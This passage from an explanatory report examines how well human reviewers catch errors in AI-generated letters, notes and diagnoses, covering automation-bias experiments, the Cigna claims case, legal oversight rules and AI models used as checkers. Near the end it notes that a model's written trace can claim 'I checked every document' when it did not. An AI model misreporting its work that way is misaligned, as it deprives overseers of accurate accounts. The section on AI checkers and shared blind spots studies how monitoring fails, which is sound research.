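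These duties, which apply from December 2027 at the earliest, mostly concern what an overseer can do. A benefits office could largely meet them with a clear screen, a training course and an override button, even if its staff never pressed the button. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, drew on Article 14 in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), its draft guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the authority went further in that draft, arguing that assessors must use their power to overrule the algorithm when the case warrants it.

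California's three requirements, the ICO's criteria and Article 14 do not prohibit penalising reviewers who disagree with the software. An organisation could therefore satisfy the wording of each and still mark reviewers down for disagreeing.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known example of very fast approval comes from Cigna, a large US health insurer. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, which checked the tests and procedures on a claim against a list of those the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If they were not on the list, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject it on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. According to internal documents described in the report, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

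That comes to about 100 hours of work for all the doctors together, compared with 50,000 hours at ten minutes per claim. The average was just over a second per claim, but doctors probably did not look at each one for that long. A former Cigna doctor described approving denials in batches of 50, which took about ten seconds. In that case, nobody considered most of the claims individually.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting technology that did not use AI and helped pay doctors faster for common, low-cost procedures. It also said the review took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. PxDx was certainly not generative AI, since it matched codes and generated no text. A refusal to pay after treatment is also easier to reverse than a refusal to treat. But the patient can still end up with the bill, and according to one of the documents,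 Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal.

Patients filed a proposed class action against Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims and allowed others to continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what Cigna's doctors did or whether it was lawful.

If the reported account is right, the process would fail the human-involvement tests described above. The doctors could presumably understand the output and may have had the authority to pay a claim, but they had no time to analyse anything and did not look at other evidence. Under California's test, that failure alone would make the denials automated decisions. This comparison is only an exercise, because California's privacy law exempts much of the medical data that other laws already cover, and the British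 and European rules would not normally apply to American claims.

Cigna's strongest defence would be that people had already made the decision when they wrote the list. The ICO's draft guidance accepts a similar argument for a shop that decides in advance which payment cards it takes, since the software then only applies a human rule. The comparison works for a claim with a missing code but does not work well for medical necessity, because a list cannot show why a doctor ordered a test for a particular patient. One patient in the report had a vitamin D test because of bone pain. Cigna refused to pay for it as medically unnecessary, and an outside reviewer later reversed the refusal.

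A separate 2024 report by the same two organisations described pressure on reviewers who took longer. Debby Day, a former medical director at Cigna, told them managers had threatened to fire her for working too slowly. Nurses prepared the cases she reviewed, and she said she had found mistakes in their work. Cigna replied that it does not allow its doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation and expects thorough, independent reviews. If her account is accurate, she had the skill, the evidence and the formal authority, but using them put her job at risk.

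Such a process would be harder to recognise from outside if a language model wrote the letters. A standard letter gives the patient a reason to suspect that nobody has read the file, but a model could give each patient two fluent paragraphs about their own symptoms and the relevant policy, above a doctor's signature.

### Who answers when the reviewer misses an error?

The doctor who signs a denial can also be blamed for it. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, protecting the system and the organisation behind it.

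One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the early blame fell on the control-room operators. A relief valve had stuck open, but the operators believed it was closed because a light on the panel had gone out. That meant only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators had the authority to act, but they misunderstood the state of what they were controlling because of the panel's design.

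The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is less clear-cut. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. The driver was at fault, but Uber had given one person a job that people are known to do badly.

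There is a reasonable case for holding reviewers personally responsible for what they approve. A signature means little if the signer can never get into trouble for it, and a reviewer who bears no responsibility might stop reading. Doctors and engineers accept this responsibility as part of their professions, and a police officer in California who signs an AI-assisted report vouches for its facts.

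But a missed error is weak evidence of carelessness. In the housing agency example, the 20 reviewers miss 12 wrong drafts a day, which averages about three each per working week, even if everyone works equally hard. If the agency disciplined people for every miss, it would eventually discipline all of them, and they would probably start changing more drafts that were right. The 12 errors are a predictable result of the model's error rate, the time allowed and the number of staff, all of which the agency chose.

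The agency should always answer to the claimant for the error, because she had no say in how it divided the work. Data protection law already tends to hold the organization responsible, as when the Dutch authority fined Uber as a company. Within the agency, it seems fair to blame a reviewer only if the agency can show that the five conditions were met and that the reviewer ignored something they had a fair chance of noticing. If the reviewer had four minutes and a target for agreement with the model, whoever set those terms is responsible, along with the official who signed the risk acceptance. The provider should also answer for the error if it knew that its model tended to skip attachments and did not tell the agency.

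## How often do reviewers catch errors in generated content?

Whether a reviewer had a fair chance of noticing an error depends on how many errors capable people notice when they try. Ordinary records do not show this, so researchers plant errors or compare finished documents with a reliable original. Their results vary widely. Doctors editing AI-drafted messages caught about a third of the errors, while professional transcriptionists correcting dictated notes removed about nine-tenths of the serious ones.

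### Doctors editing drafted replies

The experiment closest to everyday output review is by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 messages like those patients send through an online portal. Each came with an AI-drafted reply to edit and "send", and four of the 18 drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the wrong drafts on average, and only one physician addressed all four.

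Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four drafts. One misspelled a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses to a parent whose child had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

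Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each wrong draft without editing it, but at least 65% sent it with the error still in it. So at least four of the 20 physicians edited each wrong draft but left the error in place. An agency that treated edits as proof of careful reading would have counted those four reviews as careful.

After the exercise, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Reviewers don't know which errors they have missed, so a board can't learn much by asking them how well the review works.

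This was a small study, with one hospital system, invented patients and four errors. With four different errors, the catch rate might well have been 20% or 50%. Still, if the housing agency's reviewers caught a third of its 30 wrong drafts a day, they would stop 10, compared with 18 at the 60% rate assumed earlier.

### Physicians and radiologists given wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues tested a slightly different arrangement in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Participants made their own diagnoses and could look at a model's recommendation if they wanted to. All 44 were physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to work through six written cases.

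The researchers randomly chose half of the physicians to receive ChatGPT-4o's six recommendations unaltered, and gave the other half a version with deliberate errors in three of them. About 70% of the participants in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from then scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

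The group with sound advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the flawed group had no planted error. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the physicians chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. That is a drop of nearly 29 points, but still much better than the result in Biro's study, probably because Qazi's physicians had to reach a diagnosis themselves, and some never looked at the model's answer, while Biro's physicians started from a finished reply. The physicians in Pakistan also had more than twelve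 minutes per case, which few people who approve drafts all day will get.

Physicians in the trial could still be misled after 20 hours of training. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later study by the same researchers, tested warnings as a remedy.

Older research on mammograms, which did not involve generated text, found an even larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

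Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

People may defer to a human expert as readily as to an AI system. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same bad advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. A reviewed AI draft should therefore be compared with a reviewed draft from a colleague, since reviewers miss mistakes in those too.

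### Hiring and lending

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025) reports the largest recent experiment outside medicine, conducted by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In it, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated, others from one that the researchers had designed to be fair.

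The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, although their own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

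In a 2025 study, Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to screen job applicants using AI recommendations that favoured some racial groups. When the bias was severe, participants followed the recommendations in up to 90% of their choices.

Neither experiment asked people to check generated text, but both are relevant to a kind of error that a language model can also make. A recommendation to prefer one qualified applicant over another rarely looks wrong by itself. The discrimination is in the pattern across hundreds of recommendations, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time can't detect it. More careful reviewers would probably not help much. To find it, a board would have to compare outcomes between groups.

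### Dictated notes and a hospital chatbot

Some evidence looks more encouraging. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking in health care, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. These percentages are the share of notes with at least one error serious enough to affect a patient's care, directly or indirectly. They come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which studied 217 notes that doctors at two American health care organisations dictated in 2016.

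Professional transcriptionists and doctors both reviewed these notes, and the transcriptionists removed most of the errors. Software turned the recording into text, a transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor then checked and signed it. The transcriptionists cut the share of notes with a significant error from 63.6% to 14.7%, and the doctors cut it to 7.8%. The number of individual errors fell from 468 to 41 after the transcriptionists' review, a net reduction of 91%, and to 21 after the doctors' review, a net reduction of 49% in the errors that remained.

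The doctors had the harder job in one way, since the transcriptionists had already removed the obvious errors. But the transcriptionists also had advantages that a board could copy. Their whole job was correcting text, they could check it against the recording, and each note had about two significant errors, which kept them alert. Many of the errors were also easy to see, such as "driving an Academy" for "driving a Camry".

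Newer systems make fewer such blunders, and the errors that remain can read smoothly. O'Kane and colleagues mention a tool that transcribed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day as at least ten minutes. They suspect that a fluent note containing a serious error gets less scrutiny than a rough draft. So the 2016 figures show how well skilled editors can review clumsy text, and probably overstate how well the same editors would review polished text.

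A trial in two Chinese hospitals found no sign that doctors simply adopted a chatbot's conclusions. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use a chatbot alone before seeing a specialist, to use it with staff help, or to see the specialist as usual. The chatbot asked about symptoms and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report. Consultations were 28.7% shorter when patients had used the chatbot alone.

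The researchers then looked for traces of the chatbot in the doctors' notes. A classifier did barely better than chance at identifying which patients had used it, and the researchers found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

This is good evidence that the tool did not change what doctors wrote, but it gives no catch rate, because nobody had planted errors. The reports and the doctors' notes disagreed in only about 3% to 6% of cases, and many other notes were missing. If the chatbot usually suggested what the doctor would have done anyway, a doctor who followed it blindly would have left much the same notes as one who ignored it. The hospitals had also made copying difficult by having doctors view the report on the patient's phone and write their own notes after talking to the patient. That may have protected patients better than vigilance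 could, and an office where reviewers edit the model's text directly lacks that protection.

### Why omissions are harder to catch

A reviewer can check a false statement by looking it up, but has to know what the text should contain to notice an omission, such as the missing employer's letter. O'Kane and colleagues make the same point about medical notes.

The reasoning is persuasive, but the measurements are less clear-cut. In Biro's study, five of the 20 physicians caught the missed ketoacidosis, and no more than seven caught any of the other errors. With 20 people, that difference could easily be chance. In the dictated notes, missing words made up 35% of all errors in the raw text and 41% in the signed version, so they were slightly more likely than other errors to remain. Nobody caught the omission of "PRN", medical shorthand for "as needed", from a prescription for the opioid oxycodone.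 Without it, the instructions were to take a dose every four hours, whether or not the patient was in pain.

The strongest evidence comes from breast screening, where an omission is a cancer that the software fails to mark. Sánchez describes a 2026 study by Taib and colleagues, who tracked the eye movements of ten readers in Britain's National Health Service as they examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them, even though the readers had the whole image in front of them.

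The physicians in Biro's study also had the relevant facts on the screen, because the parent's message described the child's symptoms. The housing agency's reviewer has a harder task because they have to open a separate file to find the employer's letter.

Omissions also seem to be common. In the studies of AI-written medical notes that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, 1.47% of the sentences in the notes contained invented information, while the notes left out clinically relevant content from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. The inventions were more often dangerous, with 44% serious enough to change a diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. In one direct comparison with clinicians, the AI omitted less but invented more. An organisation that replaces human notes with AI drafts may therefore end up with fewer omissions, but its reviewers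 have to find the gaps in an account they didn't write.

### Invented cases in court rulings

Even errors that are easy to check, such as an invented court decision, get through if nobody checks them.

A Georgia trial judge signed an order in a divorce case that relied on two nonexistent decisions. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order, as is common in American courts. The wife pointed out the false citations on appeal, and in June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals set the order aside in *Shahid v. Esaam* and fined the lawyer $2,500. The court suspected that the citations came from generative AI.

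Two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious factual errors, including invented quotations. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley published in October 2025, the judges explained that an intern working for Neals had used ChatGPT and a law clerk working for Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both judges wrote that the drafts had gone out before their chambers' usual checks.

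A reviewer with the authority and skill to reject the Georgia order approved it, while the federal drafts did not go through the review that might have caught their errors. In all three cases, the losing side or its lawyers found the mistakes, and they had a strong reason to check each citation. Court procedure includes people with that motive, but most benefit claimants have no lawyer, and a patient who gets a reassuring message has no reason to look for an error in it.

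### When a reviewer makes results worse

As in the housing agency example, reviewers lower the share of right outputs when their mistaken corrections outnumber the errors they fix.

The mammogram experiment is a rough test of whether review improves accuracy. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating for 45.5% of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion, but a wrong rating for 17.7% of those with a right one. The suggestions alone were right 70% of the time, and these radiologists raised that only to about 71%. Inexperienced radiologists lowered it to about 62%, so they would have been more accurate if they had accepted every suggestion.

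If only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong and the very experienced radiologists had kept the same habits, they would have lowered accuracy from 95% to about 80%. This probably overstates the drop, because neighbouring ratings on the scale are a matter of judgement and radiologists might have disagreed less often with a system that was nearly always right. But in the earlier calculation, too, the same reviewers did more harm than good once the model improved.

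How often reviewers catch errors is a more pressing question when the model outperforms doctors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal resources. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

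The two arms differed in more than the presence of a human, so the trial does not show that the physicians made the model's results worse. The researchers had carefully developed the prompt for GPT-4 working alone, while the physicians wrote their own, and eight of the 50 had never used such a model. The trial tested access to a chatbot rather than review of its output, since nobody gave the physicians the model's best answer to approve or reject.

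That was in 2023, and models have improved a lot since. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time. 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that generalist doctors were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

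The comparison did not include the specialists or teams who would normally handle the hardest of these cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Even so, the gap is large, and it would be unwise to design a review process that assumes the reviewer is generally the better diagnostician.

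Review could still be useful. The study compared the system with doctors working separately, but the value of review depends on what doctors do with the 17% of cases the system gets wrong. If they corrected a quarter of those errors and spoiled 2% of the right answers, accuracy would rise from 83% to nearly 86%, even though the same doctors would get only 36% right by themselves. People can often recognise a mistake in an answer they could not have produced, just as an ordinary reader can spot a wrong date in an expert's article.

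On the other hand, if the doctors replaced the system's diagnosis with their own every time they disagreed, accuracy would fall to 36%. A reviewer who is weaker than the system helps only by intervening where they have a specific reason to think the output is wrong. The best reason is usually information the model did not have. For example, a doctor who has just seen the patient struggle to stand up has grounds for overruling a model that was given only the notes. In another 2026 study, published in *Science*, a model outperformed physicians on written reasoning tasks. According to EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning*, the researchers noted that clinical decisions also depend on interpreting images and assessing the patient at the bedside, which remain difficult for current systems.

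### What changes when errors are rare

Errors were far more common in the experiments than in a reviewer's normal work. Biro's physicians faced errors in 22% of the drafts, Dratsch's radiologists in 30% of the later suggestions, and Qazi's misled group in half the cases. Researchers raise the error rate because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to observe enough mistakes. Sánchez concludes that the mammogram experiments show readers can be misled, but don't show how large the effect is in routine work.

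Catch rates probably fall when errors become rare. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Biro's team suspected a similar effect in their own experiment, because most of the drafts were fine. If so, a physician who sees one bad draft in 200 may well catch fewer than a third of the bad ones.

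Other differences suggest that reviewers catch more errors in practice than in experiments. Doctors often know their real patients, and they are more likely to worry about harming one than about mishandling a fictional message. Planted errors may also be subtler than the ones a particular model makes. These differences make it risky to apply an exact percentage from an experiment to a workplace, but they don't seem large enough to justify assuming that reviewers catch nearly everything.

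Improving the model can protect patients more than closer review does, even if reviewers then catch a smaller share of the errors. If 22% of 1,000 messages are wrong and reviewers catch a third of the errors, about 147 wrong messages go out. If 1% are wrong and reviewers catch only a tenth, nine go out.

Breast screening offers the best evidence from real work in which problems are rare. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez describes, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the standard two human readings, and screen-reading work fell by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were no more common. These radiologists were presumably as open to bad suggestions as those in the experiments, but the system's help outweighed its mistakes. The result doesn't carry over directly to written work, because a radiologist can check a marked spot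 by looking at it, while someone reviewing a generated letter may have to read a whole file.

An organisation can measure its own reviewers, but this is slow when errors are rare. If 1% of outputs are wrong, auditors would have to recheck about 2,000 outputs to find 20 errors. If the reviewers had caught ten of those, their true catch rate could plausibly be between about 27% and 73%.

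## What improves review, and what could replace it?

If an organisation finds that its reviewers miss half of the errors, it can change how they work, add another check, or rely on something other than review. Most of the evidence on these options comes from medicine and online experiments, so it may not apply to an office where staff approve letters all day.

### Deciding before seeing the draft

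Reviewers who start from a finished answer tend to look for reasons to agree with it. Stating their own decision first should weaken that tendency. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describe a model of medical supervision in which trainees state their own diagnostic reasoning before they look at the AI's.

At the housing agency, the main benefit may simply be that a reviewer who has to enter "award" or "refuse" before the draft opens has to read the file, which includes the employer's letter.

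Giving a first answer does not offer much protection by itself, though. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments in which every participant gave a first answer. In the first experiment, 192 people from an online recruitment site each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They then questioned a chatbot, knowing that it was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, compared with 75% for the chatbot's own answers. Each participant faced one question that the chatbot had answered incorrectly beforehand, and 72 of the 192 still answered it correctly. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

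The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read an answer from GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, so they would have done about as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer. The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. A $15 bonus for each correct answer, offered only to the second wave of participants, did not prevent this.

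Neither experiment had a group that skipped the first estimate, so the estimate may have helped a little. Participants also had less knowledge to base their estimates on than an experienced caseworker has. People who score 55% on two-choice questions are mostly guessing, so they have little reason to keep their answer when shown a confident one.

In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, reading the model's arguments for both options before the conversation seemed to help people on questions the chatbot got wrong. The half who read them answered more of these questions correctly than the others did. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and overall accuracy did not clearly improve. But the agency could easily show reviewers a draft award next to a draft refusal in close cases, and this would be worth testing.

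Recording the first decision also shows what the AI's answer changed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed their mammogram readings after seeing an AI system's output. Some changed a rating because the system flagged something they had missed, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the system was the main reason. An agency that logs the first decision, the final one and the reason for any change can distinguish useful corrections from deference to the AI.

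A reviewer who decides independently does most of the work that the tool was supposed to save. That may be acceptable for refusals, where a mistake can make someone lose their home, but it may be hard to justify for every award.

### Links to evidence, and why explanations do less

People defer more to outputs that are harder to check, according to research that Liu and colleagues review. Linking each statement to the page that supports it should therefore help. If the draft gives a monthly income, the reviewer can click through to the payslip and compare the figures in seconds. The developers do most of the work, although someone also has to test whether the links lead to the right passages.

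Links do not help reviewers find omissions, because no sentence in the draft links to a letter that the model left out. The software could also list every document in the file that the draft does not cite. For the claimant with reduced hours, that list would include the employer's letter and perhaps the application.

Liu and colleagues report that explanations of the AI's reasoning do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. This could happen with the mistaken refusal, where every step of the explanation would be correct but the decision would still be wrong.

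The freelancers' growing confidence suggests another reason. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became surer of the final answer whenever they found support for any of the claims leading up to it. A longer explanation gives readers more claims to confirm, and most of them may have little to do with the mistake.

A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about *procedural traces*, written accounts of the steps a model reports taking. A model can write "I checked every document" whether or not it did. An explanation is most useful when it lets the reviewer quickly check something that would expose a mistake, and a link to the source usually does that better than more text.

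### Confidence signals

A system can also direct reviewers' attention to the outputs that are most likely to be wrong. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, reported in June 2026 in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured light.

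The rating was the average confidence of three language models in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if it was 100%, and orange otherwise. Even a green light came with a standard safety warning.

The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Flawed advice had lowered scores by 14 points in the team's earlier trial, so a true effect near the middle of the interval would be a worthwhile gain, but one at the lower end would hardly matter. The treatment group received both the accuracy figure and the lights, so the trial cannot show which of them helped.

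The researchers also wrote the errors themselves, which may have made the lights look more reliable than they would be in practice. One of the three rating models was GPT-5.1, from the same family as the model that wrote the recommendations. It might easily detect an inserted error but miss one of its own. If the other two models made the same mistake, the physician would see a green light on a wrong diagnosis, which is probably worse than seeing no light.

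Running three more models costs little compared with a physician's time. Testing whether the signal works on an organisation's own errors costs more than running the models. The housing agency could take letters it later had to correct, run the original drafts through the system, and count how many got a green light.

### Seeded errors and training

Seeded errors measure the catch rate, and they can also improve it if reviewers find out afterwards what they missed. Ordinary review gives reviewers almost no feedback, because someone who approves a wrong refusal may never hear of it again. Seeding also makes errors more common, which helps because people look less carefully when they rarely find any.

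The best evidence on improving review comes from the baggage-screening experiments described earlier. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues showed volunteers long runs of pictures that rarely contained a target, broken up by short bursts in which targets were common and volunteers were told whether they had been right. The volunteers then missed fewer of the rare targets, mainly because they had become more willing to report one. They did not get better at telling targets from clutter. If reviewers in a benefits office became more willing to report errors in the same way, they would also make more mistaken corrections.

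An organisation should therefore also include drafts it knows are correct, and tell reviewers when they have introduced an error into one. If the housing agency seeded 20 drafts a day, it would need three to ten extra hours of review, plus the time of someone who can write convincing mistakes. Most of the mistakes should resemble the model's real failures, because reviewers will get better at finding the kinds of mistakes they practise on, such as misspelled names.

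Training is cheaper, but there is less reason to expect it to work. The physicians in Qazi's first trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI and were still misled. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other work suggesting that AI support helps doctors more when they also learn how to use it, but that is a different skill from resisting the tool's mistakes.

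Knowledge of the subject may protect people from automation bias better than knowledge of AI does. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of only 20 radiology residents, those with more training were much less prone to this bias. Experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment also resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, but they still followed many of them. For medical students, Liu and colleagues suggest exercises with AI-written lists of diagnoses, some of which sound plausible but do not fit the patient's physiology. Benefits staff could practise similarly on drafts that cite the right rule but ignore a document.

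### A second reviewer

A second reviewer usually adds less than the first reviewer's catch rate would suggest, because two people tend to find the same errors hard to catch. If each catches 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, the second catches 60% of what the first missed, for a total of 84%. Suppose instead that half of the errors are wrong figures, which each reviewer catches 90% of the time, and half are omissions, which each catches 30% of the time. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall, but together they catch 99% of the wrong figures and only 51% of the omissions, or 75% of all errors.

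In general, if two checkers miss shares *m₁* and *m₂* of the errors, then

*P(both miss) = m₁·m₂ + cov*

where *cov* is the covariance, a measure of how far their misses coincide. In the example, *m₁·m₂* is 0.16 and the covariance is 0.09, so both miss a quarter of the errors. If they had exactly the same blind spots, both would miss 40%, and the second reviewer would add nothing.

Mistaken corrections add up too. At the housing agency, one reviewer per draft leaves 23 wrong letters a day, 12 from missed errors and 11 from good drafts the reviewer spoiled. If a second reviewer also reads every draft, either reviewer can change it, and their mistakes are independent, fewer than 5 errors get through each day, but the reviewers spoil between 22 and 23 good drafts. The agency then sends out about 27 wrong letters a day instead of 23, with twice the reviewing hours.

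Review by two people works better if they decide separately and a third person settles their disagreements. There would be about 37 disagreements a day, and if the third person is right four times out of five, about 12 wrong letters go out. The second reviewer must not see the first one's decision, since a trusted colleague's approval can be as hard to resist as a fluent draft. This arrangement is expensive, so it makes most sense for a small number of serious decisions, or when the second reviewer has a different skill, such as reading the claimant's language.

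### AI systems as checkers

An AI checker can read the entire file for every draft and does not get tired. Chen and colleagues tested five language models as checkers on 19 tasks. Each task included a request, several customer reviews and another AI system's recommendation. One request was for a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The recommendation either met all the criteria or broke exactly one. They also varied the procedural trace, from none to a detailed account in which the recommending system claimed to have verified every criterion.

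Confident traces rarely fooled the five models acting as checkers, which rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations at every level of detail. But the models also rejected many correct recommendations, 39% without a trace and 60% with the most detailed traces. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two Anthropic models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

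Some of these rejections occurred because the reviews did not show which restaurant they described, so a checker could not connect a complaint about prices to a particular place. Adding the restaurant's name to each review reduced Qwen3-Next's rejection rate with the most detailed trace from 96% to 65%. But in three of the five models, longer traces still led to more rejections of correct work. The checkers sometimes treated a claim as false when no review confirmed it. Qwen3-Next's stated confidence did not help identify wrong rejections, since it averaged about 94 out of 100 for those and 95 when the model rightly accepted a recommendation.

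Every wrongly rejected draft goes back to a person, which can use up the time the checker was meant to save. In the researchers' calculation, switching from no trace to a detailed one is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 15 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. That might be true of a refusal of housing benefit, but it would not be true of most office work. An organisation should therefore test a checker on work known to be correct as well as on known errors.

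The near-perfect catch rate probably would not carry over to the housing agency. In the experiment, the checker always had the review that exposed the wrong recommendation, and each error broke a single clear criterion. The experiment did not test the harder case, where the checker has to notice that a decisive document is missing.

Shared blind spots are also a serious problem for AI checkers, because developers train their models on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If a checker misunderstands a benefits rule in the same way as the drafting model, it will approve every letter that repeats the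 mistake, and a reviewer who sees "AI check passed" may look less closely.

Giving the checker a different job seems more promising than asking it for a second opinion. Without seeing the draft, it could list every fact in the file that affects entitlement, and ordinary software could then flag any that the draft omits. Both models could still miss the same letter in the file, but at least the checker would not start from a persuasive account that leaves it out.

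### The case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that fixes like these go far enough. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. The policies rely on people to spot an algorithm's mistakes and overrule it at the right times, but Green argues that the evidence mostly shows people can't.

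Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight is itself harmful. It reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a flawed system it could not otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, the blame shifts from the officials and vendors who chose the system to the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

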